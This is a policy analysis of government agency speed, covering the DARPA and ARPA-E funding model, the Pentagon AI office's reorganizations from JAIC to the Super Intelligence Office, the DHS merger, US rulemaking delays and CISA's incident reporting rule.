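An agency that relies on peer review has to find reviewers, wait for them to read the proposals and combine their opinions into a ranking. A DARPA program manager can phone an expert for advice and then decide. Program managers also have few people above them to persuade. At ARPA-E, they all report to the same deputy director, and DARPA has only one more layer. However, DARPA has become less independent within the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that DARPA was now among the offices consolidated under his leadership (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

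DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it can leave a field by letting its contracts run out. An agency with laboratories must find work for their staff and equipment every year, which uses up money before anyone has proposed anything new.

Short terms also encourage managers to hurry. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review ordered by Congress, reports that former ARPA-E managers said having only a few years motivated them. The drawback is that managers leave while their projects are still running. About 70% of the ARPA-E projects in the review had at least one change of manager, but the reviewers found no sign that the changes did harm.

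Tolerating failure probably saves time too, although this is harder to show. Officials who expect to be blamed for every failed project will ask for more evidence before they approve a new one. A manager who can stop a project after six months can approve it with less evidence.

These features speed up choosing and changing projects more than starting programs. ARPA-E managers spend the first 12 to 18 months of a three-year term designing a program, inviting proposals and looking after projects they have inherited. ARIA, which copied the model, reached its first full projects nine months after its first managers arrived. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), the American intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, hires slowly because its managers need a high-level security clearance before they can start, as Bonvillian explains in *IARPA*.

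### Where the model fits

Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E, and their two co-authors advised it. In their 2018 paper, Azoulay and colleagues reduced the model to four features: a flexible organization, programs that managers design themselves, managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and close management of those projects afterwards. They suspected that the features work best together, though nobody had tested this for research agencies. For instance, a manager who takes risks in choosing projects but cannot change or stop them later may do worse than an ordinary peer-review panel.

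They argued that the model suits research with a practical mission and measurable goals, on a technology that exists but is still immature. It also helps if good ideas in the field often fail to reach the market. Energy fits because new products need a lot of capital and must immediately compete with established suppliers. Medicines fit less well because large drug companies already buy promising start-ups. The model is a poor choice for pure science, such as particle physics, and for steady improvements to existing products.

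There is little evidence on DARPA itself. According to the paper, only two academic researchers had ever had access to its internal archives. DARPA's famous successes, such as the internet, are also a poor basis for judging its method, because a funder that backs many unlikely projects needs only a few to succeed.

### Choosing projects against the reviewers' advice

ARPA-E collects reviews but doesn't have to follow them, so its program managers' choices can be compared with the reviewers' rankings. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, which outside experts had scored from 1 to 5. For each program, they counted the proposals the manager had chosen and identified which would have won if the agency had taken the same number from the top of the ranking.

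Of 165 completed projects, together worth $393 million, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. An extra point in the average score still raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 points if managers had followed the ranking strictly. Between two proposals with the same average, managers tended to prefer the one reviewers disagreed about. They liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer and did not seem to mind if another reviewer had scored it very low.

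The projects that managers chose against the ranking did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney compared publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment, using three ways of ranking projects by their scores. Of their 15 comparisons, 13 showed no significant difference. In the other two, projects chosen despite ranking poorly on their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the measured results. One reviewer's strong objection may therefore deserve more attention than managers gave it.

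The results are encouraging for manager discretion but far from conclusive. With only 165 projects, the estimates are imprecise. When projects are ranked by average score, the figures for patent applications are consistent with managers' unconventional choices doing anywhere from roughly 20 points worse to 25 points better. The study also lacks outcomes for the highly rated proposals that managers turned down, so it is unclear whether those would have done better. Kearney disclosed that he was an investor with a venture firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

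The study measured results. It also did not compare how long ARPA-E and a peer-review agency take to make an award. ARPA-E still has to wait for its reviewers, so it probably saves less time than DARPA does.

### Changing and ending projects

DARPA-style agencies have a reputation for ending failing projects quickly. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* notes that an ARPA-E manager can do so at their own discretion. But managers ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, according to a National Academies review that takes its figures from an earlier analysis by Goldstein and Kearney. The review describes these 440 projects as completed, but elsewhere counts only 234 completed by the end of 2015, so the true share could be as high as 11%.

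Managers changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share of projects changed was probably higher because the agency's database did not record smaller changes. Managers also rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter. A red rating meant the team had missed a major milestone and might not recover. Only 7% of the ratings were red, and about a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter. No rule required managers to stop a project after a certain number of red ratings, and some projects with several in a row went on to finish.

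Most adjustments gave projects more money or time. Managers added an average of $0.2 million to projects that had started with about $2.3 million, and extended them by about half a year. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) nevertheless found that managers reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that managers had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. This is consistent with managers cutting the weaker projects, though the cuts themselves may have caused some of the difference.

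The power to end a project may matter even when managers seldom use it, because it makes them more willing to start risky projects and gives teams a reason to meet their milestones. But ARPA-E mostly used its close management to give projects more time, so an agency that copies the model should not expect cancellations to free up much money.

IARPA appears to be stricter. It often pays several teams to pursue the same goal and scores them all on the same measures, and it typically drops at least one team in each phase. It spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing, but a manager can decide much more easily with comparable scores than by judging a single team against its own milestones.

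Hart and Kearney (2017) reported in *ARPA-E* that 580 of the agency's teams had received about $1.5 billion by February 2017, formed 56 companies and raised more than $1.8 billion from private investors. Companies with ARPA-E money also raised more than other clean energy start-ups, though some of that difference may come from managers picking companies that investors would have liked anyway. Hart and Kearney supported the agency but still wanted managers' discretion to exist alongside peer review, which they considered better for steady, lower-risk science.

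### Copies that went less well

Copying DARPA is still popular. ARPA-H, the health department's version, asked Congress for $945 million for fiscal 2027 in its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), more than three times ARPA-E's annual budget in 2017. Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 but provided no money until 2009.

The least successful copy of DARPA was probably the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), which Congress authorized in 2002 as part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Bonvillian, who has written several studies of the DARPA model, explains that the department never let HSARPA operate as a separate unit within its science directorate and instead placed it under a conventional budget and policy office. Much of the early staff, many of whom had come from DARPA, left in frustration. A senior official tried to rebuild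 the agency between 2009 and 2013, but the first Trump administration moved away from the idea.

HSARPA had the ARPA name, a legal mandate and experienced people, but it lacked the short chain of approval that lets a manager's decision take effect. This supports the view that the model's features depend on one another, since hiring people who are used to deciding for themselves achieves little if another office still controls their programs. The evidence is slight, though, and Bonvillian mentions the agency only in a footnote in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* and declines to evaluate it. HSARPA may also have had a harder task, because it was supposed to find technology for existing agencies with immediate needs, such as the Secret Service and the Coast Guard.

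Even a copy that keeps its managers' freedom depends heavily on their talent, and Azoulay and colleagues warned that this dependence grows as managers get more freedom. Managers are also less accountable than most officials, because they may have left before a program succeeds or fails, and a failure may not hurt their next career move. The main check on them is informal, because they want a good reputation among the researchers they will work with afterwards.

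Close management does not guarantee careful administration either. ARPA-E's award holders must meet a domestic manufacturing requirement, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) found that the agency did not always make the site visits that were part of overseeing compliance. ARPA-E's management accepted the auditors' recommendation.

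### Why a regulator cannot decide this way

A failed ARPA-E project costs the government a couple of million dollars, while a success could change an industry, so it makes sense for a manager to back a proposal that one expert loves and another thinks is hopeless. A regulator approving a product that might hurt people should do almost the opposite. It would be reckless to approve any product that had a single enthusiastic supporter, and one tester who finds a serious danger should usually count for more than several who found nothing.

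Regulators must also treat like cases alike and give reasons. Even funders who pass over the highest-scoring proposals can face complaints about fairness, as Goldstein and Kearney note. If a US regulator orders one company to withdraw a product while a competitor with the same test results may keep selling, the company can ask a court to overturn the order as arbitrary. Taylor could acceptably choose one team over another for "cultural fit", but a court would not accept that as a reason for banning one company's product and allowing another's.

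Frequent turnover causes a similar problem. When an ARPA-E project gets a new manager with different tastes, the manager and the team can renegotiate the milestones. But regulated companies need the rules to mean the same thing after an official leaves, so the regulator has to write down its standards and past decisions and train new staff to follow them. That work takes time, and DARPA can mostly skip it.

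Regulators can still borrow parts of this approach. They already use judgment in choosing whom to inspect first, and they could hire experts for fixed terms or remove layers of approval without letting one person decide the outcome. An evaluator has more room for discretion than a regulator because its reports do not bind anyone. It could let a single scientist decide which danger to study next and drop an unproductive line of research. But if different scientists tested two companies' models by different standards, nobody could compare the results.

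## Where an agency sits and what mergers cost

A DARPA program manager needs two people's approval to start a program. An official elsewhere in a large department may need many more approvals, including some from people running rival projects. The number depends largely on where the agency sits in the department. Since 2018 the Pentagon has tried several positions for its main AI office, which began as the JAIC, became the CDAO in a merger, and took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

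### How a reporting line affects speed

Suppose an AI office needs the Army's maintenance records and the Army refuses. Neither can give the other orders, so the dispute goes up to the lowest official in charge of both. In the Pentagon that is usually the deputy secretary, who runs the department from day to day. If the AI office reports to the deputy secretary, its head can raise the matter at their next meeting. If it reports to the chief information officer, its head must first get the dispute past someone who may need the Army's goodwill for something else.

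Every official in the chain can also overrule the agency or ask for changes, so a longer chain usually means more signatures. Rank also affects how an agency deals with other offices. In 2025 the Pentagon reorganized the office that oversees weapons testing and abolished its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. More junior staff took on the deputies' roles alongside their existing jobs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It is hard to tell whether losing staff or losing rank did more harm, because the office lost both at once.

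Placing an office near the top of a department also has drawbacks. A deputy secretary has little time for any one office, and an office that depends on one powerful patron is vulnerable when that person leaves. An agency's formal position also may not show whom it answers to. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department but has answered informally to the White House.

### The JAIC's first two years

GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended a central, well-funded organization for AI. In April 2018 officials confirmed plans for a center to bring together roughly 600 AI projects, MeriTalk reported. Deputy defense secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the founding memo on 27 June. It placed the center, the JAIC, under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and gave it the job of speeding up the delivery of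 AI and coordinating AI work across the department, according to the law firm Covington (2018).

The Pentagon wanted the center to launch its first large projects within 90 days, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub*. But the center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, did not take over until around the end of 2018, about eight months after the April announcement. He told senators on 12 March 2019 that he had been in the job for a little over two months (Shanahan 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). At first he had a small staff, mostly military officers whom the services had lent for six months at a time. These officers would have been due to leave at about the time they had learned the work.

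The JAIC did produce useful tools, but they were small for a center that was supposed to spread AI through a department of about three million people. In 2019 it gave a special operations helicopter unit a tool that predicted engine faults, and it tested software for mapping wildfires from aerial video. In spring 2020 it took only a few months to build Project Salus, which gave the National Guard and the military command responsible for North America forecasts of pandemic supply shortages. It also began work on the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform on which other military offices could build their own AI.

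The Department of Defense requested $208.8 million for the JAIC's research and development in fiscal 2020 but planned only $34.1 million for each of the next four years. Plans for later years often change, but an organization that expects its budget to fall by more than 80% will find it hard to promise other offices lasting support.

### What RAND and government auditors found

Jack Shanahan asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, to assess how ready the Pentagon was for AI. RAND held 68 interviews with defense and other federal officials and 34 with people in industry and universities, mostly in 2019. Its 2020 report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the Pentagon had made it "exceedingly difficult" for the JAIC to succeed.

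The services had to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC, but the center could not redirect the money or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could list projects, though even that was difficult because nobody had settled what counted as AI. RAND could not determine whether the center could submit its own request in the department's long-term budget process. Many interviewees inside and outside the Pentagon were unsure what the JAIC was for.

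RAND proposed two remedies. The first would have given the JAIC power over the military services' AI budgets and personnel. According to Breaking Defense (2019), this would have required Congress to reverse its recent efforts to return authority to the services. The second would have strengthened the services' own AI organizations under existing law.

The JAIC had commissioned the study and stood to benefit from the finding that it needed more power. But RAND also criticized the center for having no five-year plan and no goal precise enough to base one on. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the JAIC still needed a standard definition of AI and an accurate way to count AI projects. GAO found in 2022 that the department's AI strategy did not fully describe the resources needed to carry it out. GAO also found that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining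 and identifying its AI workforce, as FEDweek reported. An office without these basic figures cannot easily plan its hiring or show that a reorganization has made it faster.

Congress strengthened the JAIC in the defense act for fiscal 2021, which made the center report to the deputy secretary and let its director spend up to $75 million on developing and buying AI, according to C4ISRNET. Until then the JAIC had no purchasing authority of its own, so for two and a half years it had to work through other agencies' contracting offices.

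### The merger that created the CDAO

The JAIC had little time to use its new position. On 8 December 2021 deputy defense secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which would absorb the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's organization, and Advana, a platform for analyzing the department's data. The Defense Digital Service was a small team of software engineers, many from technology companies, who took on urgent problems around the department.

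*Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* (Gill, 2022) reports an official's reasoning for the merger. The four bodies handled data, software and AI separately, although an AI project needs all of them. Under one chief, they could build a single set of tools.

The CDAO opened on 1 February 2022, and the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* set 1 June as the deadline for full operation. Defense News (2022) reported that the department declared it had met the deadline. The whole process was fast, taking less than six months, but the CDAO inherited staff, projects and offices, and the Pentagon itself defines "full operating capability" and certifies when it has been reached.

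The merger also left some old reporting lines in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that a 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer. Hicks could not change this by memo, so the data officer worked with the CDAO but still formally reported through the chief information officer. The merger did put a supervisor between the Defense Digital Service and the secretary's office. The service's engineers had relied on direct access to that office to get past officials who blocked their work.

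The leaders of two of the merged bodies left in 2022: David Spirk, the chief data officer, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's last director. Groen was retiring from the military, so his departure may have been unrelated to the merger.

### Departures and a move down in 2025

The CDAO lost many more people in 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists departed officials who had recently run the office's data analysis, purchasing, command-and-control work and large military experiments. The departures were public, but the official who called the office "clearly in crisis" spoke anonymously. The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate after a review of spending and staffing, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

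The Defense Digital Service lost almost all its staff. Eleven of its 14 employees accepted a government offer to resign early, and its director, Jennifer Hay, and the other two also planned to leave, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff Resigns Due to DOGE*. Hay had expected the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to call on her engineers, but it mostly ignored them. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that staff blamed DOGE for their departure. None of them seems to have blamed the 2022 merger. This is speculation, but the digital service might have been able to make a stronger case for its usefulness if it had still worked directly for the secretary.

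Department-wide cuts explain some of the CDAO's staff losses. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell by 10.7% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The CDAO does not publish comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far its losses exceeded the department's average.

Most of these people left before the office's next move. On 14 August 2025 deputy secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Rumors of a merger with DIU and other offices had circulated since at least the spring. Employees with other job offers may leave when they hear their office could disappear, so an agency can lose staff before anyone announces a reorganization.

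Former officials disagreed about the move. Jack Shanahan said it signaled to the military that AI "isn't a priority", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought the services might not yet be using AI widely enough to do without a powerful central office. A third former official thought the move could be good if it meant AI was becoming an ordinary part of the department's work.

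RAND had heard a similar argument in its interviews with companies. One interviewee said that centralizing AI work at the start had been essential, and that breaking it up too early would probably have done harm. RAND inferred that a successful central office should eventually close, but expected the JAIC to take ten years or more to reach that point. Feinberg moved the JAIC's successor down the hierarchy seven years after the JAIC was founded.

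The Congressional Research Service called the change an "effective demotion" and pointed to DIU, which senior officials said had lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary. Congress had required DIU's director to report directly to the defense secretary, and the research service suggested Congress could consider the same requirement for the CDAO.

Douglas Matty, the CDAO's chief, left in December 2025 after about eight months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Michael told the outlet that good engineers had left because the office "wasn't moving to capability", meaning it was not delivering working products. Michael had joined the Pentagon only that May and had just taken charge of the office, so he had some incentive to say it was already broken.

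### The office in 2026

Cameron Stanley became the office's fourth permanent chief in under five years. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and promised that its programs would continue without interruption. The new name follows a September order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and does not give the office new powers.

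The table lists the changes.

| Date | Office | Head reports to | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | JAIC | Chief information officer | Deputy secretary creates the center |
| January 2021 | JAIC | Deputy secretary, under a new law | Limited power to buy AI |
| February 2022 | CDAO | Deputy secretary | Merger of four bodies |
| August 2025 | CDAO | Under secretary for research and engineering | Reviews of its charter and main platforms |
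| November 2026 | Super Intelligence Office | No announced change | New name and website |

Even a change of name can leave suppliers and military users unsure whom to ask for a decision. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the renamed office's new website names only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. The Pentagon would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, its main AI software for combining intelligence and directing operations, and an anonymous source said that several senior posts were empty.

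### The case for merging

Officials had sound reasons for bringing these offices together. A department with hundreds of separate AI projects will pay several times for the same data cleaning and security approvals. Companies may have to explain one product to a dozen offices. A small office also needs its own staff for budgets, hiring and contracts, while teams in a larger office can share them.

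Mapes told Federal News Network, for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), that the 2025 move had let the CDAO give up its separate business office and concentrate on delivery. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026), the under secretary told Congress that the department's research and technology bodies had pursued different strategies and duplicated one another's work. He had cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six and put one official in charge of each. Both men run the merged structure, so they are hardly neutral, but a list of 14 priorities gives little guidance on where to spend money.

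The strongest evidence in their favor is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, four months after moving the CDAO down, and by Michael's count 1.4 million people had used it within five months. They had entered 65 million prompts, about 46 each, so many probably used it lightly. Even so, the JAIC never reached nearly that many people.

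A reorganization slows work before it saves time. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to produce a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued one on 9 January, 148 days after the order. Michael may have finished a draft earlier, and a government shutdown took up several weeks, but the office spent part of that time without a settled plan.

### The Department of Homeland Security

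DHS shows merger costs on a much larger scale. President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, and by 1 March 2003 it had absorbed most of its 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees. There were good reasons for the merger. For example, customs and immigration inspectors at the same border crossing had worked for different departments, and the merger put both jobs in one agency.

Legally merging the agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took a few months, but combining their operations took much longer. The agencies arrived with different payroll, accounting and computer systems. GAO put the department's transformation on its list of high-risk government operations in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later. DHS did not receive a clean audit opinion on all its financial statements until fiscal 2013. Congress did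 not merge its own oversight of the department, and the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to answer to.

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, lost the most when it was merged into the Department of Homeland Security. Its director had sat in President Clinton's cabinet, but after the merger reported to the homeland security secretary, whose main concern was terrorism. After the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress made FEMA's head the president's principal adviser on emergencies and barred the department from taking away FEMA's main functions. Congress evidently thought the merger had contributed to the failure, but FEMA had other problems, including inexperienced leaders, so Katrina does not prove that the merger caused it.

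The merger that produced the CDAO was tiny by comparison, and all its parts were already in the Pentagon. The greater harm probably came afterward, as each new chief or superior reviewed the office's purpose again while staff waited to learn what would survive.

### How much the JAIC's position slowed it down

The JAIC's low position and limited powers clearly made it worse at coordinating other people's work, and more technical skill would not have changed that.

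Reporting lines and mergers explain less about why the JAIC's own products were few and small. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that even with sustained investment from 2019, AI for office work would take up to five years to spread across the department, tools to help analysts five to ten years, and most AI in weapons more than ten. The methods of the time needed large sets of labeled examples, which the military often lacked or could not share between systems. The JAIC would have faced the same shortage even if it had reported to the deputy secretary in 2018.

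Computing problems also held back the JAIC, which planned to run its shared platform on JEDI, a single cloud contract for the whole Pentagon. Legal challenges from losing bidders delayed JEDI until the department canceled it in July 2021, so the JAIC had to find other arrangements. Demand was weak too, because many potential users did not know what the JAIC offered and the military services were setting up their own AI organizations.

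Later events point the same way. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary for more than three years, yet Horowitz still judged in 2025 that the Pentagon had been "too slow" to spread AI. GenAI.mil then grew quickly under an official ranking below the deputy secretary, because by then companies sold general-purpose models that were useful without much military data and that people already wanted to use. It also had the defense secretary's public support, which an office can have without reporting to him.

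A department can also use written rules to give an office some of the benefits of high rank. Hegseth's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement slowing AI delivery unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An office that can get an internal rule waived within a month depends less on help from senior officials. But a board that acts quickly may also waive a safety check whose value is not obvious until something goes wrong.

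The JAIC's data problem was partly a result of its position, because the military services owned most of the data and the JAIC could not make them share it. An office with power over the services' budgets might have gotten more. But changing the reporting line was not enough. The office had answered to three different superiors, and in May 2026 Mapes was still warning that none of its AI tools would succeed unless the department got its data in order.

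## Writing binding rules

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive an internal requirement within a month because the requirement binds only the Pentagon. Agencies usually need years to make a rule that binds private companies. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, began work in 2022 on a rule that would make companies report cyberattacks, and had not finished it by November 2026. In the same period, it ordered other federal agencies to fix dangerous software flaws within days. The EU AI Office had an easier start because the law it enforces already set out the main duties and when they would begin.

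### The steps of a US rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires little more than notice, public comment and a short explanation of the final rule. Most of the work of writing a rule now comes from requirements that courts, presidents and Congress have added since.

Drafting is often the slowest step. Staff gather evidence, consult other departments and write the rule, along with an explanation that can run to hundreds of pages. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) reports on a study of 90 air pollution rules, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about four years on average to publish a draft and another year and a half to issue the final rule. Pierce, a law professor, mainly blames the courts, which throw out a rule if the draft did not foreshadow it or left out a study the agency relied on. An agency therefore has to nearly finish its rule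 before asking for public comment.

The agency also estimates costs and benefits. A 1993 presidential order requires a full analysis, including a comparison with alternatives, for rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. Other laws and orders require smaller analyses. CISA's draft reporting rule has 13 headings for these, including small businesses, paperwork, energy supply and the protection of children.

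The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before the agency publishes the draft and again before it issues the final version. The order allows 90 days for this, with extensions. The office has cleared many final rules in a few weeks, the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but it once held a worker safety rule for three years, according to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*.

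The comment period normally lasts 30 to 60 days. Answering the comments takes much longer, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The final rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule. Opponents can sue, and a court may suspend the rule while it decides. In many of the air pollution cases, the EPA kept changing its rule for years in response to petitions and lawsuits.

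### How much delay the steps cause

Many American legal scholars believe these steps have made rulemaking so slow that agencies try to avoid it, a condition they call "ossification". Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. Scholars usually say the process slowed down in the mid-1970s, so they compared the years before and after. Rules took only a little longer in the later period. The department finished most of them within a year of publishing the draft, and the vast majority within two.

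Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. A review essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, cites two older studies with similar findings. One, from 1992, examined 150 EPA rules and found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. The other examined 71 rules that courts had sent back and concluded that the courts had not significantly impeded the agencies.

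Pierce objected that the Yackees began measuring too late, at the publication of the draft. He estimated that including the drafting time would raise their figure from two years to between six and eight. That estimate is weakly supported, because he applied the EPA's ratio to a department whose rules include routine ones, such as those setting the dates of hunting seasons. But he is right that the study leaves out a long stage of the work.

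Pierce's main objection was that the Yackees had misunderstood ossification, because nobody who accepts the idea expects ordinary rules to be slow. He thought it affects the hundred or so rules each year with large economic effects, and that averaging these with thousands of minor rules hides their delays. Every study of these bigger rules has found that they take many years, though Pierce conceded that most of those studies looked at only one or a few rules. He admitted that he had long believed the ossification thesis, and called for a large, systematic study of major rules.

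Both sides could be right, because they are mostly measuring different things. A binding rule on AI developers would almost certainly fall into Pierce's category of controversial, high-stakes rules, so the Interior Department's averages would be a poor guide to how long it would take.

### CISA's incident reporting rule

In May 2021 a criminal cyberattack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major US East Coast fuel pipeline for several days. No federal agency had a full picture of such attacks, because most companies did not have to report them. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies to report a serious attack to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

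Congress left much of the law's substance to CISA. *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), in the U.S. Code, requires the final rule to define which organizations and incidents the law covers. The reporting duties begin only on the dates the final rule sets. Congress gave CISA two years to publish a draft and another 18 months to issue the final rule.

CISA asked the public for information, held listening sessions and consulted other agencies. Its draft rule on incident reporting was still in interagency review when the deadline passed on 15 March 2024, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Lawmakers urge CISA to issue proposed rule for incident reporting* (2024). CISA published the draft on 4 April, only 20 days late.

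CISA's draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of that, an average of about $400 a year per organization. Industry's largest cost would be becoming familiar with the rule.

Companies objected more to overlap with the more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in force. One of these covers about 72,000 defense contractors, who report to the Pentagon and would be the largest group under the new rule, according to Poireault's *US* (2026). CIRCIA exempts a company that already gives another agency similar information on a similar schedule, but only after CISA has signed an agreement with that agency. CISA therefore has to remove the duplication one agency at a time.

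The comment period, originally 60 days, ran until 3 July 2024, according to Covington's *CISA proposes rules for critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting* (2024). The final rule was due by October 2025, but in September 2025 the government moved the date to May 2026. CISA said it delayed the rule because many commenters wanted it to be narrower, clearer and a better fit with existing rules, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025).

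Others gave less flattering explanations. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees CISA, said the administration had "burned seven months doing nothing". Lauren Boas Hayes, who used to run the program at CISA, thought the agency was always going to struggle to meet the deadline without a confirmed director to make the policy decisions. CISA had also lost staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* warned that President Trump's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule and affect its scope.

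These explanations are compatible. The new administration wanted a lighter rule than its predecessor had drafted, and no one had settled authority to decide what to cut. A Covington lawyer told CyberScoop that there were also limits on how much the administration could change without going back to Congress.

CISA then decided to consult again, and on 13 February 2026 it announced seven town hall meetings for March and April. The Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed the next day and did not resume until the end of April, according to the Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA postponed the meetings, warning that this would probably delay the rule (MeriTalk's *CISA says DHS shutdown will likely further delay CIRCIA rule*, 2026), and held them in June. Byte Back's *CISA announces rescheduled virtual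 town hall meetings for CIRCIA rulemaking* (2026) notes that federal law did not require the meetings. The shutdown probably delayed the rule by two or three months, a small part of the overrun.

The government set a third target, September 2026, and CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. A few days earlier, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The rule was still pending on 10 November, more than a year after the statutory deadline (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

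| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the draft | 15 March 2022 to 4 April 2024 | 751 |
| Public comments | 4 April to 3 July 2024 | 90 |
| Revising the rule | 3 July 2024 to 1 October 2026 | 820 |
| White House review of the final rule | From 1 October 2026, still pending on 10 November | 40 |

The formal comment period took about 5% of this time, so shortening it would hardly have helped. CISA met its first deadline almost exactly, and most of the overrun came after the comments closed, when the only legal pressure on CISA was a deadline it could miss without much consequence.

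### Emergency directives and the list of exploited flaws

CISA works much faster when it gives orders inside the government. When it took over from a branch of the Department of Homeland Security in November 2018, it inherited staff and contracts. It also inherited the power to order federal civilian agencies to secure their computer systems, a power Congress had given the department in 2014 and 2015. CISA issued its first emergency directive on 22 January 2019, 67 days after its founding and during a partial government shutdown. The directive gave agencies ten business days to check whether attackers had tampered with the records that direct internet users to government websites.

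The response to the Log4j flaw followed the usual sequence. Log4j is a free software component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. On 9 December 2021, news spread that attackers could take over computers through a flaw in it. CISA put the flaw on its public list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day and issued an emergency directive on 17 December. Agencies had until 23 December to find affected systems that accepted data from the internet and then patch, protect or disconnect them. They had until 28 December to report what they found.

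The list, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, is probably CISA's quickest instrument. In November 2021, CISA issued a standing directive that required agencies to fix every flaw on the list by a set date, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. CISA can now create a new duty just by adding an entry. Staff have little to argue about because the tests for adding an entry are narrow. A flaw must have a standard identifying number, evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy.

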